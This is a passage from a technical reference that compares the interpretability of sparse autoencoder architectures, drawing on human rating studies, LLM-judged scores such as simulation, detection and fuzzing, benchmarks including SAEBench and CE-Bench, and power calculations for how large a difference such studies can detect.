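On the Gated study's 0-to-2 scale, these counts give the transcoder a mean of 1.80 and the SAE a mean of 1.68. The difference of .12 is close to the .13 by which Gated latents scored above ReLU ones. It is even less certain, because there were only 50 latents on each side, and its 90% interval is about −.06 to .30.

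Dunefsky and colleagues fairly conclude that transcoder latents are approximately as interpretable as SAE latents. They also suggest that transcoders "incur no penalties" compared to SAEs. The data lean that way, but the interval still allows a small penalty and accounts only for chance variation from the latents. Because the team compared a single transcoder with a single SAE, we can't tell how much the result would change if they trained both again.

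The bottom row of the table shows a larger difference. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on one particular token regardless of context (Fisher exact test, p = .01). Excluding these leaves 35 interpretable latents for the transcoder and 22 for the SAE.

One possible explanation is that an SAE has to reconstruct everything in the layer's input, including the token's identity, while a transcoder needs only the parts that affect the layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues do not test this explanation and mention the single-token latents only in passing. Single-token latents are also among the easiest to explain, so they raise a dictionary's share of "interpretable" ratings even though they add little to what a researcher could learn from the token itself.

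Both sides of this comparison used the same method for choosing which latents are active, so it is informative about transcoders but provides little evidence about TopK, JumpReLU or any other such method.

### People as a check on the language model

In some more recent work, a language model does the rating and people check a sample of its judgments. Such a study can be mistaken for a human comparison of architectures because it involves human annotators and more than one dictionary.

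Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, proposed an addition to the training loss meant to reduce splitting and absorption. This penalty is larger when latents with similar directions divide a concept between them. Suppose a concept occurs on two tokens in a batch, with strengths 3 and 4. If one latent is active on both tokens, the penalty depends on the length of the vector (3, 4), which is 5. If a different latent is active on each token, it depends on 3 + 4 = 7. The penalty also depends on how similar the two directions are. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases, because it adds up activations token by token.

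For their user study, Jin and colleagues took 30 latents from BatchTopK dictionaries and from versions trained with the new penalty. The dictionaries covered five levels of L0 and were all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Three annotators recruited from their university did the same task as the language model, GPT-5-mini. They read passages with the activating words highlighted, described the latent in a sentence of at most 30 words, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it.

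This task is more objective than asking whether a latent seems interpretable, because each prediction is right or wrong. It can also be hard, as with one sample latent in the paper that responds to words for round shapes, where the new passages include both a circular bezel and the eleventh "round" of a competition.

Each annotator made 450 predictions, and here is how well they agreed with GPT-5-mini.

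| Annotator | Predictions that matched GPT-5-mini | Correlation between scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.8% | .74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | .63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | .86 |

The annotators disagreed with the model on 10, 15 and 11 of their 450 predictions. The correlations are weaker than the match rates, probably because the scores had little room to vary. GPT-5-mini scored about .92 on both kinds of dictionary in the paper's main comparison, or little more than one mistake per latent. When most latents have nearly perfect scores, a few different answers can change their ranking.

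The study supports using GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for these annotators on this task. It does not show whether people found one kind of dictionary easier to interpret than the other, because Jin and colleagues report only the annotators' agreement with the model, not a human score for each dictionary.

A human score would have been little help in comparing the two kinds of dictionary anyway. GPT-5-mini's average scores were .924 for the dictionaries with the new penalty and .921 for plain BatchTopK. If the 30 latents were evenly split, each annotator made 225 predictions for each kind, so a difference of .003 amounts to less than one prediction. When the team repeated the training five times at one level of sparsity, both kinds averaged .931. The automated comparison also covered TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries, but the annotators saw no latents from either.

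*ScopeSAE* (2026) takes a similar approach. GPT-4o scores each of 100 latents from every SAE method, and human annotators validate its judgments. The 100 latents come only from those that pass filters for how strongly they activate and in how many contexts, so producing many weak or rare latents does not necessarily lower a method's score.

For vision models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses labels instead of ratings. It compares JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The comparison measures how well their latents match the concepts annotated in two image datasets, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. This holds every architecture to the same standard, because the scores don't depend on how strict a rater is. But a latent that is clear to a person gets no credit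 if it responds to something the annotations don't include.

### The human studies side by side

The table below includes the Gated study for comparison. It leaves out the June 2024 update by Cunningham and Conerly, whose method and figures Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not describe.

| Study | Dictionaries compared | Language model | Raters | Latents per arm | Blinding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
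| Gated study, April 2024 | Gated, ReLU | Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 5 for Pythia, 7 for Gemma | 171 | Yes | Gated higher by .13 on a 0-to-2 scale (90% interval 0 to .26) |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024 | JumpReLU, TopK, Gated | Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 135 ratings | Yes | Similar distributions, with no test reported |
| Dunefsky and colleagues, 2024 | Transcoder, SAE (both ReLU) | Pythia-410M | The researchers themselves | 50 | Yes | 41 interpretable against 38 |
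| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | BatchTopK with and without an added penalty | Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 30 in total | Not described | 97.3% agreement with GPT-5-mini, with no human score for each dictionary |

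## What do automated ratings find when thousands of latents are scored?

Language models have rated far more latents than people have, with similar results. TopK, JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries score about equally well. These three newer designs beat ReLU in some comparisons, but this may depend on whether researchers match the dictionaries on reconstruction error or on sparsity. With samples in the tens of thousands, chance differences between latents hardly affect the averages. The larger uncertainties are what the scores measure and whether newly trained dictionaries would give the same averages.

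### Simulation and detection

For both main scores, a language model first reads passages that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short explanation. A judge, either a second model or the same one in a new prompt, then uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour.

In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 to explain single neurons, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $s_t$:

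$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

In detection, the judge only has to decide whether each passage activates the latent at all. If $y_m$ is 1 when passage $m$ activates the latent and 0 when it doesn't, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's guess, the score over $M$ passages is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

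This formula comes from *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which calls it "average precision", although it is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) includes the example of a latent that fires on the football position "tight end". The activations below are invented.

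| | Patriots | tight | end | Rob | Gronkowski | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True activation | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the position of tight end" | 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | .96 |
| Predicted from "names of football players" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | −.65 |

Simulation immediately shows that the second explanation is wrong. Detection doesn't on this passage, because either explanation would lead the judge to guess correctly that the passage activates the latent. The mistake would lower the detection score only on other passages, such as one that names a quarterback. Paulo and colleagues therefore call detection more "forgiving" than simulation.

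They also introduced a score called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. To compare the scores with human judgment, they asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to an accurate description of the activating tokens. The costs below are their estimates for 100 passages per latent with Llama 70B as the judge.

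| Score | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Rank correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | Activation strength on every token | $3,600 | .60 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the latent | $588 | .59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the right tokens are highlighted | $676 | .69 |

With only 81 latents, each correlation is uncertain by about .15, so the order of the three is uncertain too. Correlations of this size are high enough to separate clear latents from uninterpretable ones, but they are less adequate for comparing architectures, where the differences between averages are small. A score could rank latents sensibly within each architecture and still slightly favour one architecture.

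Automated scores also depend on which model is the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced higher simulation scores than Llama 70B on the same explanations, although their detection and fuzzing scores were similar. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) makes the stronger claim that such choices in the scoring setup dominate the variance in automated scores.

Even two detection scores may not be comparable. In their main tests, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, so a judge that always answered "no" would score .50. *SAEBench* uses 14 passages: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most strongly, and two more drawn with a preference for strong activations. If none of the random passages activates the latent, always answering "no" scores 10/14, or .71. A score of .80 is therefore .30 better than always answering "no" in the first test,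 but only about .09 better in the second.

### JumpReLU, TopK and Gated by simulation

Alongside their human ratings, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used simulation to score 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B. That is about 51,000 latents per architecture, compared with 135 in the human study. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from its activations, given as whole numbers from 0 to 10, and then predicted the latent's activations token by token from the explanation alone.

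The average correlations differed only slightly. The sentence reporting their order breaks off after describing a "small but notable improvement" from Gated to JumpReLU "and from JumpReLU". The missing words are presumably "to TopK", since TopK is the only architecture left, and that would put TopK first. If so, the order doesn't follow reconstruction fidelity, because JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity.

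Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that scores vary widely within each architecture, which the averages don't show. They also pooled dictionaries with very different L0. If the sparsity levels differed slightly between architectures, that alone might produce a small gap in the averages.

A more basic problem is that Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation. The paper's discussion section describes the test as predicting "new activations", but according to the methods section the passages were the same. Suppose a latent fires on "barge", "Tuesday" and "sodium". An explanation that lists these three words would predict the latent's activations on those passages almost perfectly, even though the latent has no single meaning. New passages might reveal that it also fires on "violin", and the score would fall.

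This leniency applied to all the architectures, so it gives no obvious advantage to any of them. But it helps muddled latents more than clear ones, so it probably made any real difference between architectures look smaller. Simulation also tends to fail to detect explanations that are too broad because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, researchers usually run it only on passages that activate the latent, which make up a tiny share of all text.

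### Why a trivial difference can be significant

With 51,000 latents per architecture, almost any difference will pass a significance test. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of .25 and the averages of two architectures differ by .005 (both numbers are invented). The standard error of the difference is

$$0.25 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{51{,}000}} \approx 0.0016$$

The difference is about three standard errors, which gives a p-value of .001. But a randomly chosen latent from the "better" architecture would score higher than one from the other architecture only 50.6% of the time, a difference too small to notice when browsing the dictionaries.

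Even that p-value is too optimistic, because it treats the latents as independent when they come in groups of 1,000 from the same dictionary. Let $m$ be the number of dictionaries per architecture and $n$ the number of latents scored in each. If $\sigma_w$ is the spread of scores within a dictionary and $\sigma_b$ is the spread of averages between comparable dictionaries of the same architecture, the standard error is

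$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}\right)}$$

Scoring more latents shrinks only the second term. With $m = 51$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma_w = .25$, a modest $\sigma_b$ of .02 raises the standard error from .0016 to .0043 and the p-value for the same difference from .001 to .24. Scoring every latent in every dictionary would lower the standard error only to .0040. Training more dictionaries would help much more but is far more expensive than scoring latents. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scores for another 1,000 latents cost about $6.

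$\sigma_b$ is mostly unknown because few studies train the same dictionary several times with different random seeds. Jin and colleagues did so at one sparsity level and found no gap between the two kinds of dictionary they compared.

### Anthropic's comparison of six variants

In August 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared six kinds of SAE on a medium-sized language model. Their standard dictionary had about 260,000 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. They added the main change from each published method to their own training setup rather than trying to reproduce the method exactly.

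The team wrote two new tests that use Claude 3 Haiku as the judge. The judge works directly from passages that activate the latent, so neither test requires a written explanation.

In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples for two latents, then chooses which latent another passage is more likely to activate. In the contrastive test, a model first writes two nearly identical sentences, only one of which involves a given concept, such as photosynthesis or the taste of coffee. The judge then guesses which sentence activates a latent that is active on just one of them. The team designed this test after noticing that a "flower" latent might respond to a description of one flower and ignore another. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

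All the newer variants did better than the standard ReLU design, and about as well as one another. The team wrote that their tests "likely do not have the resolution" to separate the newer variants. They advised against reading much into the small differences and suggested choosing between these designs on other grounds, such as ease of use. They presented the results as curves and did not state how much worse ReLU did.

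The three metrics were chosen from many candidates because they reliably improved as the training loss improved, on the assumption that a lower loss means better latents. But the newer architectures exist because they improve on the quantities in that loss, so metrics chosen this way might favour them automatically.

The objection is only partly right, because the team selected the metrics using only ReLU dictionaries, varying the number of latents and the amount of training. A metric that rises when a ReLU dictionary trains for longer doesn't necessarily rise when TopK replaces ReLU, so the newer variants could have scored worse than ReLU.

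But the selection did remove metrics that might have given conflicting results. Absorption, for example, generally gets worse as dictionaries grow, even while reconstruction improves, so an absorption metric would probably have failed the selection. The team also took the newer variants' better results as "validating our method of analysis". If they expected this outcome and used it to check the tests, it isn't fully independent evidence that the variants are better.

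A second reason for caution, which the team does not discuss, is that they compared the variants' scores at equal reconstruction error, where the newer designs usually have fewer active latents per token. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparser dictionaries tend to score higher on automated interpretability, so the newer variants may have beaten ReLU because they were sparser. The higher scores still matter to someone who needs a certain level of reconstruction accuracy, but they don't show that the newer variants' latents would be clearer than those of an equally sparse ReLU dictionary.

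### SAEBench

*SAEBench* allows architectures to be compared at similar L0. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same data in the same order, at three widths and six target sparsity levels, for one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The seven were the five already discussed (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU), a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK, and P-annealing, which changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training. GPT-4o mini scored 1,000 latents from each autoencoder by detection.

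Karvonen and colleagues report that the other architectures outperform ReLU on five of the benchmark's eight measures, but automated interpretability is not among the five they name. In the accompanying blog post, they add that TopK, BatchTopK, P-annealing, Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries are often difficult to tell apart across the benchmark's measures.

This is compatible with Anthropic's result if sparsity explains much of the newer variants' advantage. The newer designs are sparser and score higher at equal reconstruction error, but their advantage is much less clear at equal L0. Neither team tested this explanation directly, and the two tests also differ in their judges, tasks and language models.

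The detection test may also be poorly suited to finding the expected benefit. Thresholds mainly remove weak activations, but only four of the 14 test passages were chosen because they activate the latent, and the sampling favours strong activations. An architecture could therefore remove thousands of spurious weak activations with little effect on this score. The score is also coarse, since with so few passages each wrong guess lowers a latent's score by .07.

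Width and sparsity had clearer effects than architecture. Scores generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and Paulo and colleagues also found higher scores in wider dictionaries. In the human comparison of Gated and ReLU, the ReLU dictionaries were 50% wider. If human ratings also rise with width, the extra width helped ReLU, and the raters' slight preference for Gated understates Gated's advantage. A 50% increase probably has only a small effect, though, since the benchmark's widths differ by factors of four.

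*SAEBench* doesn't measure how much results vary across random seeds, because the team trained only one dictionary for each combination of settings. They partly address this by recommending that architectures be compared at several sparsity levels, to avoid mistaking noise for improvement. If two architectures were equally good and each comparison were an independent coin toss, one or the other would win at all six levels only about 3% of the time. The paper plots interpretability scores against L0 but doesn't give numbers for the gaps between architectures.

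The training recipe can change how architectures rank on the benchmark. In the first release, in December 2024, ReLU dictionaries seemed to have less absorption than the others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their ReLU training, ReLU had the most absorption of all. They believe the original result came from the large number of dead latents in the first set. Comparisons of interpretability scores could be just as sensitive to how well the baseline was trained.

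### CE-Bench and the Paulo study

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) computes its score without a judge. It uses 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1, each pair giving opposite descriptions of one subject, such as an extremely powerful computer and a useless one. The first component of the score is the largest change in any latent's average activation between the two stories. The second is the largest difference between any latent's activation on that subject and its usual level. The final score is the sum of the two components minus a penalty that grows with the number of active latents.

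TopK and P-annealing received the highest automated ratings of six architectures across 36 dictionaries, each with about 65,000 latents and all from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Gulko and colleagues chart these results but don't report averages for each architecture or the spread across seeds.

The ranking is weak evidence of whether a typical latent is interpretable. Each component depends on only the most responsive of 65,000 latents, so a dictionary could rank high with a few excellent latents and thousands of useless ones. The sparsity penalty also lowers an architecture's score if its dictionaries have more active latents, regardless of what those latents respond to.

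*CE-Bench* does not independently confirm *SAEBench*, because Gulko and colleagues used dictionaries that *SAEBench* had already scored and chose the weight of the sparsity penalty to maximise agreement with those scores. The dictionaries varied in width and sparsity as well as architecture. The two benchmarks ranked 70% of pairs in the same order without the penalty and 77% with the tuned penalty, where chance would give 50%. That leaves too much disagreement to settle a close comparison between TopK and JumpReLU.

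Paulo and colleagues built a scoring system to handle millions of latents and ran it on dictionaries with different activation functions and losses. Their main text gives no effect size for the choice of activation function, so the study adds less to the comparison of architectures than its scale suggests. Their main findings are that latents scored much better than the model's neurons, even when the team kept only the most active neurons on each token, and that dictionaries for the residual stream scored slightly better than those for MLP outputs. The earliest layers scored worst.

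Their results help explain why a test's choice of passages matters so much. Explanations written from a latent's strongest examples were concise and specific, but they often failed on its weaker activations. Those written from the whole range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad. A study that uses only the top examples to write and test explanations would miss the failures on weaker activations.

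### A blinded study with language-model judges

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) used the design of the human studies with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, as the raters. An Expander SAE is a TopK dictionary that saves storage by forcing most of the numbers in each direction to be zero. The experiment used layer 3 of Pythia-70M, where an ordinary direction has 512 numbers. One Expander dictionary kept 200 of these numbers per direction, and the other kept seven.

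The judges rated 25 latents from each dictionary. For each latent, they saw the 15 passages that activated it most strongly, under an anonymous label. They rated how coherent the passages were from 1 to 5, and either named the concept or answered that there was no clear one. The judges weren't told the architecture or how often the latent fired, so they had fewer clues than the human raters in the Gated study, whose dashboards included a histogram of activations.

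| Dictionary | Mean rating | 95% interval | Latents given a concept | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary TopK | 3.59 | 3.21 to 3.96 | 100% | .342 |
| Expander, 200 numbers | 3.72 | 3.34 to 4.06 | 96% | .415 |
| Expander, 7 numbers | 2.83 | 2.43 to 3.27 | 84% | .541 |

Mendoza-Smith correctly describes the first two dictionaries as statistically indistinguishable, but the 95% interval for their difference, calculated from the reported standard errors, is wide (about −.40 to .66). The larger Expander dictionary could be noticeably worse than the ordinary one or considerably better. The smallest dictionary scored .76 below the ordinary one, with an interval of about −1.33 to −.19. Scoring 25 latents per dictionary was therefore enough to detect severe damage, but not a subtle difference.

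Two judges each rated 25 latents from each dictionary three times, giving 150 ratings per dictionary. The repeats reduce noise in the judging, but the sample is still small and comes from a single training run of each dictionary. The judges' ratings had a rank correlation of .74, so they agreed fairly well about which latents were coherent, though they could still make the same mistakes.

The larger Expander dictionary is another case in which ratings did not follow fidelity. It had about a fifth more reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary, but the judges rated its latents no lower. All three dictionaries use TopK, so the study doesn't compare activation functions.

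### Where people and language models agree

The studies agree most closely on TopK, JumpReLU and Gated. Human raters gave the three similar ratings, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the newer designs in its tests, and *SAEBench* found them hard to tell apart. The small gaps in the simulation study don't contradict the human result, since 135 ratings per architecture could easily be too few to detect them.

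The evidence is more mixed on whether the newer designs improve on ReLU. The human raters' preference for Gated could be due to chance, but the newer variants did better in Anthropic's tests at equal reconstruction error. At similar L0, TopK mostly did better than ReLU when scored by Gao and colleagues' pattern-matching program. *SAEBench* doesn't list automated interpretability among the measures on which ReLU clearly does worse.

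Some of the apparent agreement comes from counting the same evidence twice. Karvonen and colleagues write that it has been hard to find statistically significant differences between architectures with automated interpretability, and they cite the Gated paper as an example, but the nonsignificant comparison in that paper came from human raters.

People and language models may also agree because many of their tests, including those of the Gated study, *SAEBench* and Mendoza-Smith, focus on strong activations, which a threshold changes least. One version of Anthropic's contrastive test weighted weak and strong activations equally. The newer variants beat ReLU on that version, but again at equal reconstruction error, so their lower L0 could explain the result.

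## How large a difference could the human studies have detected?

The two main human studies were too small to rule out differences that a researcher might care about. The Gated study had a good chance of detecting an advantage over ReLU only if it was at least about .20 on the 0-to-2 scale, equivalent to raters moving one latent in five up a full step. The JumpReLU study had a good chance of detecting a gap in the share of latents rated "Yes" only if it was at least about 16 percentage points. These figures, and the power and sample-size figures below, are this reference's own calculations from the published intervals and sample sizes.

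### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "the same"

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if two architectures were equally interpretable. A result can be nonsignificant because the architectures are equal, or because the study was too small to show that they aren't. Power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

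It depends mainly on the standard error (SE), which measures how much the estimate would vary if the study were repeated. A one-sided test at the 5% level calls an estimate significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all repeated studies would land below the cutoff, so the power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another .84 standard errors higher:

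$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = (1.645 + 0.842) \times SE \approx 2.49 \times SE$$

With a two-sided test, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the multiplier is 2.80.

### The Gated study

The 90% interval for Gated's advantage ran from 0 to .26. Half its width, .13, is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error is about .079. The minimum detectable difference with a one-sided test is therefore 2.49 × .079, or about .20. It would be .22 with a two-sided test.

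If Gated's true advantage were the .13 that Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated, their study would have had only a 50% chance of a significant result. If it were .05, the chance would have been about 16%. Detecting an advantage of .13 with 80% power would have taken about 390 pairs of latents, more than twice the 171 they had.

For a single site, with 57 pairs, the minimum detectable difference was between .30 and .34. Only the MLP outputs showed a difference that large, with an estimate of .40. The low power is also a reason to suspect that .40 is too high. If the true advantage were .20, an estimate would have to reach about .23 to be significant, so every significant estimate would be too high, averaging about .33.

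To support "no worse" or "equally good", the study needs a different test from the one for a significant difference. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new architecture is worse than the old one by more than a margin δ, which the researchers fix in advance. An equivalence test applies the margin in both directions, usually with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against −δ and one against +δ. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

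| Claim | What the 90% interval must do | Gated study, with an interval of 0 to .26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gated is better | Lie entirely above 0 | Borderline (p = .060) |
| Gated is no worse, to within δ | Lie entirely above −δ | Supported for almost any margin |
| The two are equivalent, to within δ | Lie between −δ and +δ | Supported only if δ is larger than .26 |

An equivalence margin wider than .26 is appropriate only if it wouldn't matter that one latent in four moved up a step. Even the claim of "no worse" applies only to the three sites combined. On the residual stream alone, the interval ran from −.28 to .12, so a sizeable disadvantage is still possible.

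If the two architectures were equal, a study would need about 920 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence to within .10.

### The JumpReLU study

Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 135 ratings for each of three architectures but did not give the counts in the text, so a calculation has to assume a typical share of "Yes" answers. Take 70% as an illustration. If the ratings are independent, the standard error of the difference between two architectures is

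$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{135}} \approx 0.056$$

There was no obvious reason to expect any one of these architectures to score highest, so a two-sided test is appropriate. The minimum detectable difference is then 2.80 × .056, or about 16 percentage points. This doesn't depend much on the assumed 70% rate of "Yes" answers, since it would be 17 points at a rate of 50% and 12 points at 85%.

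The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it aims to detect:

| True difference in "Yes" ratings | Latents needed per architecture |
| --- | --- |
| 16 points | 130 |
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,320 |
| 2 points | 8,240 |

At a single site, where each architecture received 45 ratings, the minimum detectable difference was about 27 percentage points. The study was not much better able to show equivalence. Even if two architectures had received identical shares of "Yes" ratings, the 90% interval for the difference would have extended about 9 points on either side of zero.

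Automated scores give a rough idea of how large a difference to expect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU dictionaries using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, .2 is small and .5 is medium. On Pythia-160M, the largest gap was .44, between Matryoshka and ReLU dictionaries scored by simulation, but the same pair differed by .01 when scored by fuzzing. On the second model, Apertus-8B, every gap was small. With 135 latents per architecture, a study has about a 38% chance of detecting a d of .2. If differences in human ratings are about that small, the JumpReLU study was more likely than not to miss them.

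### Matched ratings and clustered latents

The calculation for the JumpReLU study treats the ratings as independent, and they aren't. One departure from independence works in the study's favour, because the ratings can be matched by rater, site, layer and target L0. If $r$ is the correlation between matched ratings, matching multiplies the variance of the difference by $1 - r$. A correlation of .2 would lower the minimum detectable difference from 16 points to 14. (The Gated figure of .20 already includes this benefit, since it comes from an interval for paired differences.)

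Clustering works the other way. As with the automated scores, latents from the same dictionary are not fully independent, and here each dictionary supplied five. The standard correction is the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents rated per dictionary, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the ratings of two latents from the same dictionary. The relevant $\rho$ is whatever correlation remains after matching on site, layer and L0. For $m = 5$:

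| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent latents | Minimum detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 135 | 16 points |
| .05 | 1.2 | 113 | 17 points |
| .10 | 1.4 | 96 | 18 points |
| .20 | 1.8 | 75 | 21 points |

Clustering raises the minimum detectable difference only slightly when raters see five latents per dictionary, but much more in a larger study that reuses the same dictionaries. With $\rho = .05$, the minimum detectable difference would still be about 8 points even if people rated every latent in all 27 dictionaries per architecture.

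In the extreme case, a study has only one dictionary per architecture, as in the transcoder comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues, and rating more latents would not help with this problem at all.

### How much do two training runs differ?

No human study has rated several training runs of the same architecture, so $\rho$ for human ratings is unknown. Automated scores suggest it is small.

The most direct evidence comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), which audits the measures in *SAEBench*. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one training setting, using three random seeds for each, and scored every run at nine points during training. For automated interpretability, 16% of the variance in scores was between variants, 11% between seeds, and 72% between snapshots of the same run. The seeds also disagreed about which variant was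 best, so someone who trained each variant once could easily have picked a winner by luck.

Seeds accounted for 11% of the variation, but the total variation was small, so the seed effect was also small in absolute terms. Chanin scored one fixed dictionary five times, drawing 1,000 new latents each time, and the average score had a standard deviation of .004. If the snapshots varied by about as much, the standard deviation between seeds was about .0016. Individual latents vary far more. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that the middle half of detection scores ran from .62 to .80, which implies a standard deviation of about .13. The correlation $\rho$ is roughly the square of the ratio of the standard deviation between seeds to the standard deviation between latents, or about .00015. Even if the true variation between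 seeds were ten times larger, $\rho$ would be only about .015, and the design effect for five latents per dictionary would be 1.06.

This estimate is crude because it combines two versions of the detection test and comes from successful training runs of similar designs on one layer of one model. Real comparisons can include failed runs, such as the Gated paper's ReLU dictionaries in which nearly every latent was dead.

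Differences in training recipe may also matter more than seeds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained the same architectures on different amounts of data. For one ReLU setting on Gemma 2 2B, the automated score rose from .696 with 5 million tokens to .734 with 500 million, although in a less sparse setting it rose only from .703 to .712. Chanin calculates that two dictionaries scored once each must differ by at least .016 to be distinguishable from scoring noise. (For averages of three and five scorings, Chanin's text gives thresholds of 1.6 and 1.0 standard deviations, but his formula gives about 2.3 and 1.5.) If one side of an architecture comparison had a better recipe, the recipe alone could therefore produce a gap several times larger than any produced by seeds.

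Individual latents often fail to reappear in a second training run, which may seem to conflict with a stable average. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared between two runs only if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other run. Just 42% of latents were shared for a dictionary on Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger one on Llama 3 8B. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), an earlier paper, described its training runs as robust across two seeds.

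A study that rates random latents estimates the dictionary's average, so low overlap between runs doesn't by itself make its result unreliable. Two dictionaries can contain different latents that are equally clear on average, just as two opinion polls can interview different people and get the same average. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents unique to one run were easy to explain, although latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average.

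But the overlap varies by architecture, which could produce a small difference in ratings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries on GPT-2 from many seeds, including 96 for their main TopK setting. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. At about 60 active latents per token, 9.8% of TopK latents were unstable, compared with 3.4% for JumpReLU and 0.3% for ReLU. In the TopK dictionaries, stable latents had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many stable latents had perfect scores.

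If raters answered "Yes" 20 percentage points less often for unstable latents (an invented figure), TopK's extra unstable latents would lower its share of "Yes" answers by about 2 percentage points relative to ReLU, other things being equal. Detecting that difference would take more than 8,000 latents per architecture.

Gemma Scope, the best-known public collection, is unlikely to be useful for measuring seed variation. The Google DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it started from the same random seed.

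### Rater errors

Mistakes by raters do more than add noise. On a scale with a top and a bottom, they also shrink the difference between architectures, because a latent that deserves a "Yes" can only be marked down and one that deserves a "No" can only be marked up. If raters wrongly reject a share $a$ of the clear latents and wrongly accept a share $b$ of the unclear ones, the difference in their ratings is

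$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true difference}$$

With error rates of 10% each way, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4, and the sample needed to detect it rises from about 1,320 latents per architecture to 2,200. With error rates of 20%, the gap appears as 3 points and the study needs about 4,100. The Gated study's minimum detectable difference of .20 also refers to the ratings, so if errors shrank differences by a fifth, the true difference in clarity would have to be about .25 to be detected.

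Nobody knows the actual error rates, since neither study reports how often two raters agreed.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured the consistency of automated scores, and its results suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from which examples a judge happens to see. It used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between latents, which is near 1 if each latent gets about the same score every time. When the researchers only reworded the explanations, the intraclass correlation for detection was .82 on one model and .93 on the other. When they drew new example passages from the same text collection, it fell to .18 and .07. Average scores were much steadier, and mean detection on Pythia-160M stayed between .655 and .688 across four text collections.

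A human rater who sees one page of examples per latent could also be misled by the particular examples shown, though people may be less easily misled. Rating the same page twice wouldn't reveal this, so a reliability check would need to show a second rater a fresh set of examples of the same latent.

### Several comparisons at once

Three architectures allow three pairwise comparisons. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to correct for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable difference in the JumpReLU study from 16 points to 18, and detecting a 5-point gap then takes about 1,760 latents per architecture instead of 1,320. Breaking the results down by site or layer adds comparisons and leaves fewer ratings for each.

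### A study that could settle a 5-point question

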